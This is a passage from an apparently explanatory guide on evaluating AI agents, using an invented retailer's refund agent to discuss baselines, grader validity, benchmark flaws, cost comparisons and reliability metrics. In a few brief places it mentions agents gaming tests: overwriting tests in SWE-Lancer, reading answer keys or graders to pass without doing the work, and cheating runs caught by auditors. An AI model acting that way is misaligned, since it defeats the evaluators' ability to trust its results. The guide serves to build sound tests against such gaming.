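If three employees decide the same case differently, the policy may be unclear or the case may lack a necessary detail. The retailer should settle this before it counts anyone's answer as wrong. In the image study, everyone agreed on 44.8% of questions in the relaxed condition and 21.6% in the hurried one, so the conditions affected agreement as well as accuracy.

Raw agreement can look high simply because one answer is common. Cohen's kappa, a widely used statistic, corrects for this:

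*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two employees each approve 80% of claims and agree on 90% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Reports rarely describe human baselines in enough detail for readers to judge them. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on image-question benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one report stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks evaluators to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they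 were given. If there is no human baseline, it asks evaluators to explain why and provide another reference point.

Estimates can fill gaps in human baseline times if they are labelled as estimates. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR's suite has 31 tasks estimated to take humans eight hours or more, and only five of those times were measured.

### Simple software

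Some of the refund agent's score comes from easy cases that an ordinary program could handle. Such a program might verify the customer, pay every complete claim of up to $200 and pass everything else to staff. On the specification's invented weekly figures, it would correctly handle 7,200 valid small claims, 540 large ones and 360 with missing or conflicting data. Its total would be 8,100 of 10,000 requests, or 81%, even if it got every high-harm case wrong. It would also pay 1,800 claims that the policy excludes, though adding a rule about the return deadline would prevent some of those payments.

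Jaffe and Sherburn use a similar reference to put scores on a common scale, where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1:

*s* = (*y* − *y*_simple) / (*y*_human − *y*_simple)

With the program at 81%, staff at 93.1% and the agent at 95.9%, the agent scores about 1.2. Like the overall rate, this score does not show how the agent performs on the dangerous cases.

Simple software can also be a strong baseline. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) point to Agentless, which uses a language model in a fixed sequence of steps to find and repair software faults. It remained competitive with agents that choose their own steps. It is also useful to compare the agent with one that does nothing, mainly to check the benchmark itself.

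### The previous version

When the retailer updates the agent, it compares the new version with the old one on the same cases, but the average score can hide new faults. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes research on "negative flips", cases that the older model got right and the newer one gets wrong. If an update fixes ten cases and breaks eight, the agent passes two more cases overall, but the eight it now fails might all be identity checks. The team should therefore list every case whose result changed and test whether the overall difference is larger than chance would produce.

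This comparison works only if the retailer has stored enough to repeat the old test:

- Model identifier: the exact dated name, the provider that served the model and the date of the run.
- Prompts: the full text of every instruction, including the refund policy the agent received.
- Tool versions: the code of the scaffold and tools, and a copy of the test database.
- Permissions: what each tool allowed, including its payment limits.
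- Settings: reasoning effort, sampling settings, and limits on steps, time and retries.
- Tasks: every case in its exact wording, with its expected result, stratum and weight.
- Grader version: the grading code or the judge model with its prompt and rubric, and the written instructions for human graders.
- Traces: those of every run, including failed and interrupted ones.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends keeping the logs of any model that acts as a judge, and labelling each run by purpose so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final result. If the retailer later improves its grader, it can regrade the old version of the agent from its stored traces. But traces can't show how the old version would have handled a new case, so the retailer should keep that version able to run for as long as it can.

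### Why a fixed name may not mean a fixed model

Many providers offer an alias, a general name that points to whichever model version they currently recommend. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts the alias "gpt-4o" with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", a dated snapshot. If a company uses only the alias, its agent's behavior can change even though the company's own code has not. *Silent Updates* (2026) compared nine providers. All of them offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias pointed to. The name "deepseek-chat" had stayed available since May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions.

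A dated name is safer, but it does not guarantee identical behaviour. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) examines drift under a single dated name while the provider still considers the model the same. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) found that some providers changed a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without notice or a new address. They also found that services that pass requests to several providers could supply versions with differently rounded weights under one name. Rounding saves memory but can change the output.

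The best protection against wrongly blaming an update for a lower score is to run the old and new versions side by side in the same week. If the old version's stored score is 96% but it now scores 92%, the provider, the test environment or the grader may have changed, or the drop may be due to chance. A tester who compared the new version only with the stored score could have blamed the update for the drop. A retailer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the weights unchanged itself, but it still has to record the software that runs them.

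### Rival agents at equal cost

A more accurate agent may not be worth its price. Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 30% on ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Srinivasan and Menzies compared 34 runs on 48 software-repair tasks. The most accurate run cost $170.78, and one that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 percentage points lower. With so few tasks, even a gap that large could have been due to chance, so the results did not show whether the extra spending improved accuracy.

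For the retailer, the price of the model is only part of the cost. Staff handle the cases that the agent passes on, and failures cost money too. The expected weekly cost is

*C* = *N*(*m* + *rs* + *fe*)

where *N* is the number of requests, *m* the model cost per request, *r* the share passed to staff, *s* the staff cost of each of those, *f* the share that fails, and *e* the average cost of a failure. The table uses 10,000 requests, $2 per case passed to staff and $15 per failure. All the figures are invented.

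| Agent | Model cost per request | Passed to staff | Correct | Weekly running cost | Weekly failures | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.04 | 10% | 94.0% | $2,400 | 600 | $11,400 |
| B | $0.20 | 8% | 96.0% | $3,600 | 400 | $9,600 |
| C | $0.60 | 8% | 96.5% | $7,600 | 350 | $12,850 |
| D | $0.25 | 8% | 95.0% | $4,100 | 500 | $11,600 |

The retailer can drop D, which costs more to run than B and fails more often. The other three form the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no cheaper agent equals or beats on accuracy. B has the lowest total cost, though C would cost less than B if the average failure cost more than $80. But a test of 300 cases could not reliably distinguish B from C. Before calculating costs, evaluators should exclude any agent that fails a hard gate.

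To compare A and B at equal cost, the retailer can consider spending the $1,200 a week that A saves in running costs on staff checks. At $2 each, that would pay for staff to check another 600 cases. If those checks prevented 200 of A's 600 failures, the two agents would cost the same to run and fail equally often.

Matching an agent and its baseline on cost is different from matching them on time or computing power. In *TasteVal*, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert baseline. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average, so it could have made many more attempts for the same money.

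Published costs need checking before they go into such a table. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from usage records and found one published figure 11.7 times too high, apparently because reused text was counted twice. Other figures were out of date because a provider had cut its prices. The recalculated costs still left out hosting, outside tools and human review.

The choice of test cases can distort cost estimates too. In the software-repair data, the hardest tasks cost an average of $4.38 per attempt and medium ones $2.59. A sample of medium tasks alone underestimated the full cost by about 20%. The retailer should weight the costs from its stratified sample the same way it weights success rates.

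Evaluators should also check published accuracy scores before comparing agents with them. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, included a task in their test of research agents only after reproducing the published result that the agents would try to beat. They gave every agent the same hardware and 12 hours. A retailer should likewise run each vendor's agent on the retailer's own cases, with the same tools, permissions and limits.

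Testing many candidates in full is expensive, but the retailer can eliminate weak ones early. In successive halving, it tries every agent on a few cases, drops the worse half, spends more on testing the rest, and repeats this until one remains. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this method on the stored software-repair results. Their target was to pick, in 80% of decisions, an affordable agent whose accuracy the data could not distinguish from that of the best affordable one. Successive halving reached the target for $354, compared with $5,400 for testing every agent on every task. The simulation assumed that evaluators knew the cost of each task in advance, which they usually don't.

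## Building tasks and graders that measure the right thing

The specification lists the cases the retailer wants to test. Each case still needs a task that the agent can attempt and a grader that decides whether the agent succeeded. A fault in either produces a wrong score.

Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A test of identity checking lacks task validity if the refund agent can pass it without checking anyone's identity. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A test lacks outcome validity if the agent pays the correct refund but the grader marks it as failed because it searches for "48 dollars" and the agent wrote "$48.00".

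### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Both definitions come from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), who turned them into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist has three parts:

- Task validity: whether the tools work, the environment is clean and the tasks are correct. One item asks whether the developers clear all data between runs, and another whether someone has confirmed that each task is solvable.
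- Outcome validity: whether the grader suits what it grades. A grader that compares databases should accept every correct final state and also inspect records that the agent had no reason to touch.
- Reporting: whether developers disclose flaws they cannot remove, estimate the effect on scores, and publish the results of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

To write the checklist, Zhu and colleagues listed 78 benchmarks that leading AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won academic awards. They studied 17 popular benchmarks for agents, along with earlier reports of faults, established practice in software testing and their own experience. They then audited ten of the 17. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had limitations in reporting. The ten were popular open-source benchmarks, not a random sample, so the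 results do not show how common these flaws are in general.

Many of the audit's items record whether developers took a precaution, not whether it worked. The audit gave SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair, full marks for task validity and credited τ-bench with manually checked answers, but later reviews found many faulty tasks in both.

### High scores without the ability

In some τ-bench tasks, the user asks for something the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. The grader compared the final database with the expected one, so an agent that returned an empty response also passed these tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 35% on the airline tasks.

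The retailer could easily make the same mistake. Of the 300 test cases in its invented specification, 20 fall outside the refund policy, 60 involve refunds too large for the agent to pay, and 50 come from people who fail the identity check. The agent should not issue a payment in any of these 130 cases. A grader that checked only the payment ledger would pass an agent that did nothing on at least 43% of the test.

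KernelBench tests whether agents can write correct and fast programs for graphics processors. Its grader ran each program on random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version. The grader varied the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or arrangement in memory, so some faulty programs passed. Zhu and colleagues asked a model to find flaws in a sample of programs and write extra tests, which they checked by hand. The new tests showed KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

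In CVE-Bench, agents try to exploit real weaknesses in web applications. In one attack, the agent tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, so a delay confirms the guess. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This inflated success by 32.5 percentage points, close to the 33-point correction Zhu and colleagues report for the whole benchmark. A refund grader would have a similar flaw if it only searched the trace for an identity check, because an agent could run the check, ignore a failure and issue the refund anyway.

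Flaws can also lower scores. OSWorld tests agents on everyday computer tasks, and 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks stopped working because live websites changed after the benchmark's release. As a result, one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks was 28 points too low.

### Wrong answers in τ-bench

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that τ-bench has unambiguous criteria for success because it compares the resulting database with the expected one. But the grade can still be wrong if the expected database is wrong. According to the page *τ-bench (airline, original)* from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or instructions.

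*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) corrected the tasks one by one. In one, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows compensation only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wants neither. But the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Other tasks told the simulated customer to pay with "the credit card" when the account had two, and the grader accepted only one. *SABER* found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. It estimated that errors in the benchmark limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks.

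The corrections changed which model came first:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

Each score is the average of three runs on 50 tasks, so the small gaps in the original results could be due to chance. GPT-5's rise of almost 34 points is too large to be chance, although part of it may come from clearer instructions, which make tasks easier.

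A reference solution, a worked example that should pass the grader, does not protect against this kind of error. τ-bench had one for every task, but if the answer key expects a certificate that the policy forbids, the reference solution sends it and passes. Someone also has to compare the key with the policy. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with emotional customers, replayed reference solutions automatically and then reviewed all 580 tasks by hand. The manual review found 101 that needed correction.

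### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Expert review can miss faults too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects, and an agent solves one if its changes to the code pass hidden tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a new audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

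In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things the description hadn't requested. For example, one problem described a single fault, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

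About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If all of them were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the other 362 problems. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass about 5% of the tasks with incorrect code.

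OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while a parallel review by five engineers per task found 249. By then, the best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. Even by the lower count, 27% of the tasks were broken, so the model must have passed some of them.

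### Which benchmarks have been repaired

CVE-Bench's developers fixed both its flawed check for pause commands and a shortcut that let agents contact a forbidden server directly. The online repository for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* has a patch for τ-bench that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38%, and another for the broken OSWorld tasks, though these could break again if the websites change. It also includes a suggested fix for SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming whose tests agents could overwrite. For KernelBench and the website-task benchmark WebArena, it gives steps to reproduce the flaws but lists no repairs.

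Sierra, which developed τ-bench, corrected the answer keys in *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026. The repository page for *τ-Bench* lists more than 75 task fixes, based on the work of Cuadron and colleagues. They include removing wrong expected actions and impossible constraints, and clarifying instructions. Researchers can also use Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps the 26 airline tasks without known problems. A retailer comparing published τ-bench scores therefore has to check which version produced each score.

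### Building one refund task

The $48 kettle refund shows how to build a sound task. The customer is genuine, the kettle arrived broken, and the claim is valid.

The tester first fills the database with a fictional customer, an order for the kettle, a delivery date and the card used to pay. The database also needs records that make mistakes possible, such as an order for a toaster from the same customer and an account belonging to someone with a similar name. The tester keeps the test system's date fixed, because otherwise the return deadline will pass and the correct result will change from a payment to a refusal. Princeton HAL removed some airline tasks because they referred to past dates, which made the requested actions impossible.

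A language model usually plays the customer. Its instructions specify who the customer is, what went wrong, what the customer knows and what outcome they will accept. The instructions have to include every detail that affects the correct result, and they should forbid the model from inventing facts. If the model makes up that the customer's kettle broke when it fell off a table, the agent may be right to refuse the customer's request, and the run no longer tests the intended case.

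The agent works with the same tools as in live use, but connected to the test database. The tools should enforce the same limits and return the same error messages as they do in live use. If a tool stops working during a run, the test software should end the run and report a technical fault rather than an agent failure.

Before every run, the software restores the database and deletes anything the agent has saved. If a $48 payment remained from an earlier run, the agent would correctly refuse to pay the customer again, but the grader would record a failure. The agent must also have no access to the answer key or the grading program, since some agents use them to pass without doing the work.

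The reference solution verifies the customer, finds the order, pays the $48 refund and confirms the payment. The tester runs it through the real tools and grader. If it fails, the task or the grader is broken. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists broken tasks and graders among the common hidden causes of misleading scores. A second person should also work out the correct result from the refund policy without seeing the answer key.

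The grader then compares the database before and after the run. It should find one new payment of $48 to the original card and a new status on the kettle order. All other records should be unchanged, apart from logs and timestamps. Without this last requirement, an agent that also refunded the toaster would pass. *Agent-Diff* (2026) uses such comparisons to grade 224 tasks in business software. Zhu and colleagues found that OSWorld and WebArena checked only the records relevant to each task, so an agent could do extra damage without losing marks.

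The grader also confirms from the trace that the identity check came before the payment, but it should not require a fixed order for steps where order doesn't matter. One airline task in τ-bench accepted only one sequence of three booking changes, although the policy allowed others. Cuadron and colleagues replaced that sequence with a list of acceptable ones. When the correct result is a refusal, the grader should look for evidence that the agent did the work, such as an order lookup and a message that gives the reason and explains how to appeal.

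Next, the tester tries three deliberately bad agents. One does nothing, one pays without verifying the customer, and one pays the $48 twice. All three should fail. The tester then runs a few real agents and reads the traces. If capable agents fail every time, the task is more likely broken than too hard.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether the agent or the task is at fault for a failed run. The reviewer reads the trace, the policy and the answer key. If the agent clearly broke the policy or ignored the customer's main request, the agent is at fault. The task is at fault only if the agent did neither and a flaw in the specification best explains the failure. The reviewer should also read some successful runs, because failed runs reveal only the faults that lower scores.

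### How closely simulated customers resemble real ones

A simulated customer lets the retailer repeat the same conversation hundreds of times, but it may be easier to deal with than a person. Its instructions include the order number, so it can give the number immediately, while a real customer may search for an old email, send a photograph of the wrong receipt or stop replying.

Sierra's voice tests show how much the simulation can affect scores. Voice agents from three providers completed 31% to 51% of tasks when the simulated caller spoke clearly and did not interrupt. With accents, background noise, poor connections and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%. The agents often misheard a name or email address, failed to authenticate the caller and could not complete the rest of the task. An easy simulation can therefore overstate how well an agent performs, but these results don't show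 whether the harder one matches real callers.

A simulation can also exaggerate the benefit of a safeguard. When Cuadron and colleagues made an agent ask the customer to confirm each change before making it, its score on the corrected airline tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.7%. The simulated customer has the details of the request in its instructions, so it can easily spot a wrong date or amount. Real customers may approve a change without reading it. Cuadron and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users don't capture how much human feedback varies.

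The retailer can check whether simulated conversations are about as long as past chats, and whether simulated customers leave out details or change their minds as often as real ones. It can also ask employees to play the customer in a sample of tasks. If the agent does much worse with employees than with the simulated customer, the simulated customer is probably too cooperative. The retailer should keep the simulator's model and prompt the same between tests, because otherwise a change in the simulated customer could look like a change in the agent.

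### Programs, models and people as graders

| Grader | Best use for the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Amounts, recipients, the order of steps and unchanged records | Rejects correct results that its author did not expect |
| Model judge | Whether a message explains the decision accurately | May pass a polite conversation that includes a forbidden payment |
| Person | Disputed cases, and labels for checking the other graders | Slow and expensive, and standards can change over time |

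Grading programs work best when they check records rather than wording. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. In WorkArena, where programs check records in business software, it found no wrong verdicts among 24 failed runs. WebArena, which matches the text of answers, had wrongly failed 21.7% of the runs reviewed. The WorkArena sample is small enough that the true error rate could be as high as 14%. The review covered only failed runs, so it does not show how often either benchmark passes runs that should fail.

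A program that checks only the final database misses violations of rules about how the agent should act. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites research on airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In that research, 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

Model judges can read the whole conversation, but the same paper found that a consistent judge is not necessarily accurate. One judge graded each of 2,160 runs on airline and retail tasks twice. It gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's database check on only 56.2%. Some of the disagreement may come from answer-key errors that Cuadron and colleagues say τ²-bench inherited.

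Human labels give a clearer comparison. Two people reviewed 120 runs and identified 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the setup, and giving it the policy or the full transcript did not help. A stronger judge passed 6, and when given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred. That result is partly by design, because the program is built to detect changes in tasks that call for none. It would pass a refund of $480 instead of $48, because it doesn't check the amount. It also needs an answer key, which live cases lack.

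A grader's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. The paper tested automatic checks that approved or rejected an agent's changes before they took effect. In the runs that the paper traced, these checks rejected valid requests because the summary they received left out the order's status or the fact that the customer had authenticated. A retailer could cause the same problem by shortening the traces it gives its judge to save money.

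Human reviewers are not a perfect reference either. Engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro for OpenAI identified low-coverage tests, which can let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. In a parallel review, AI agents put that share at 4.1%. The retailer should therefore use programs to grade whatever can be checked against a record, a model to judge the meaning of messages, and people to check both.

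### Validating a model judge

The retailer should validate its judge on one narrow question at a time, such as "Did the agent mislead the customer about the refund?" Two people label each run without seeing the judge's verdict, then settle any disagreements. The retailer can use their labels to calculate the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad runs it flags) and specificity (the share of good runs it passes).

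Overall agreement between a judge and human reviewers is less useful. If 2% of runs contain a misleading message, a judge that passes every run will agree with the reviewers 98% of the time, but its sensitivity will be zero.

Finding enough bad runs is the hard part. If 2% of runs are bad, people would have to read about 5,000 random runs to find 100 bad ones. The team can save time by collecting failures from older versions of the agent or by inserting errors into good conversations. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, however, which would make the judge look better than it is. Zhong and colleagues tested their auditing models on earlier runs in which agents were known to have cheated. Auditors from all three model families flagged every case, and human reviewers agreed with their verdicts on a sample of clean runs.

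If the team uses labelled runs to improve the judge's prompt, it needs different labelled runs to test the revised judge. It should also repeat the validation whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the judge flags 90 of 100 bad runs and passes 190 of 200 good ones. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. The retailer then uses it on 1,000 new runs, and it flags 70, or 7%.

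The flagged runs include bad runs that the judge caught and good runs that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these figures, the estimate is (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.85, or about 2.4%. Of the 1,000 runs, about 24 are bad, and the judge flags 21 of them. The other 49 flagged runs are good. The uncorrected figure of 7% is almost three times the corrected estimate.

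When bad runs are rare, a small error in specificity can change the estimate a lot. With 190 of 200 good runs passed, the 95% interval for specificity is about 0.91 to 0.97. The corrected rate would be 4.6% at a specificity of 0.97, but at 0.91 it would be negative, which is impossible. A negative result means the judge flagged fewer runs than its expected number of false alarms, either by chance or because its specificity was higher on the new runs. It doesn't prove that the agent made no errors. The team should label more good runs and report an interval that includes the uncertainty in both the judge's sensitivity and its specificity.

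The correction also fails if the judge is barely better than guessing. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. If they add up to 1.05, a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

A less visible failure occurs when the new runs differ from the labelled ones. Suppose an update makes 5% of runs bad, but with a new kind of error that the judge catches only 10% of the time. The judge would flag about 5.3% of runs. With sensitivity still set at 0.90, the formula's estimate of the true rate would be about 0.3%, so the update would look like an improvement. This could easily happen with forbidden payments, since the judges in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* missed so many forbidden changes. The team should measure sensitivity separately for each serious type of error, and specificity for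 common, rare and high-harm cases.

The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. If the reviewers misunderstand the refund policy, the correction will move the judge's count closer to their incorrect one.

An estimated rate of 2.4% can help the retailer compare two versions of the agent, but even if accurate, it cannot show which runs are bad or confirm that no payment went to an impostor. For hard gates, the retailer needs a program that checks every payment and people to review any case it cannot settle.

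## Measuring reliability over repeated and altered runs

Sound tasks and accurate graders can show whether an agent succeeded on one run. But the same agent may fail the task an hour later, or when a customer words the request differently. Testers can detect these failures by repeating runs and changing the conditions.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a steady agent and an erratic agent attempt the same ten tasks several times, and each succeeds in 80% of its runs. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the other two. The erratic agent solves each task four times in five. The retailer could use the steady agent much more safely, because its staff could handle the two kinds of request that always fail, whereas any request might fail with the erratic agent.

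Two measures bring out the difference. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the agent solves a task with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A benchmark's score is an average over its tasks, so two agents can both score 0.80 on single attempts and still differ in reliability. A steady agent solves the same 80% of tasks every time and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. Over five attempts, the steady agent scores 0.80 on both pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once, and pass^5, the share solved every time. The erratic agent's expected pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or almost 1, and its expected pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

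Outcome consistency measures how often repeated runs of a task end the same way. Each task's score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of runs in which the agent solves the task. The score is 1 if the agent always solves the task or always fails it, and 0 if it solves it half the time. Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
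|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

An agent that fails every task on every run has an outcome consistency of 1.00, so that score means little without the success rate.

pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as code with good automatic tests. A customer who asks for a refund gets one attempt, and a correct payment tomorrow does not undo a wrong one today. Sierra introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024 for work like this, where customers need the same result every time.

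Testers have to estimate *p*, and raising the observed success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^*k* on average, so Sierra counts combinations instead. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimate of pass^*k* is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 0.60, while squaring the observed rate of 0.8 gives 0.64.

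Outcome consistency is similarly biased when testers calculate it from a few runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because it would happen to succeed in all five runs of some tasks. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

### Repeated runs of recent models

Real models can differ in the same way as the two invented agents. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each model eight times on every task. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each passed 44% of their runs. Sol passed all eight runs on more tasks than Astra (18% versus 13%), but Astra passed at least once on more tasks (76% versus 64%). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also passed all eight runs on 18% of tasks, although it passed only 28% of its runs overall.

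*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence to the refund agent's work. Each model was run 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of all runs and passed all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of them. Its failures were therefore concentrated in the other 52.5% of tasks, where it passed about 36% of runs.

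Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, was closer to the erratic agent. It passed 51.7% of runs, but it passed all 20 runs on only 10.9% of tasks and failed all 20 on 10.7%. It had mixed results on the remaining tasks, which made up almost four in five. A company that tried each of these tasks once would have learned little about how the next attempt would go.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k also depends on how hard the tasks are. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks in which an agent works through software interfaces. Every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%, so the models differed mostly in consistency. The leading models' pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average, while that of the small model GPT-5.4 mini was 26.3 points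 below.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is a poor way to estimate the success rate of a long task. Wan and colleagues compared chains of 20 linked subtasks with the same subtasks done separately. Multiplying the separate success rates gave a predicted completion rate of 41%, but the models completed 74% of the chains. Part of the gap arose because the chain grader did not check every intermediate step. Success on different steps also tends to be correlated, since a model that can handle the start of a task can often handle the rest. The retailer should therefore measure the success rate for whole refunds rather than assume that six steps at 99% each give 94%.

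Runs made close together may miss some of the variation. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, but 12 in a later run with the same prompts and the same reported model name. The data were not enough to tell whether the provider had changed the model or its results varied more than the first three runs had suggested. This gives the retailer a reason to spread repeated runs over several days.

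### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating identical runs measures only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, sets out a broader framework. Stephan Rabanser and five colleagues at Princeton University identified four recurring concerns in how engineers judge safety-critical systems, such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, and turned them into twelve metrics. Each metric ranges from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

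| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and calls |
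| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with faults ÷ normal success rate, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with changed formats ÷ normal success rate, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success rate with reworded requests ÷ normal success rate, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
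| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − the average severity of the tasks with a broken rule |

**Consistency.** The researchers ran every task five times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero on models that allowed it. Results still varied because of factors such as tiny rounding differences on the provider's computers. An agent that runs at a higher temperature in live use may be less consistent than this test suggests.

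The metrics for actions and resources can show differences between runs that all succeed. Suppose four runs of the $48 kettle refund cost $0.10 each and the fifth costs $0.60. The mean and standard deviation are both $0.20, so if the retailer measures only cost, *v* is 1 and the score is exp(−1), or about 0.37.

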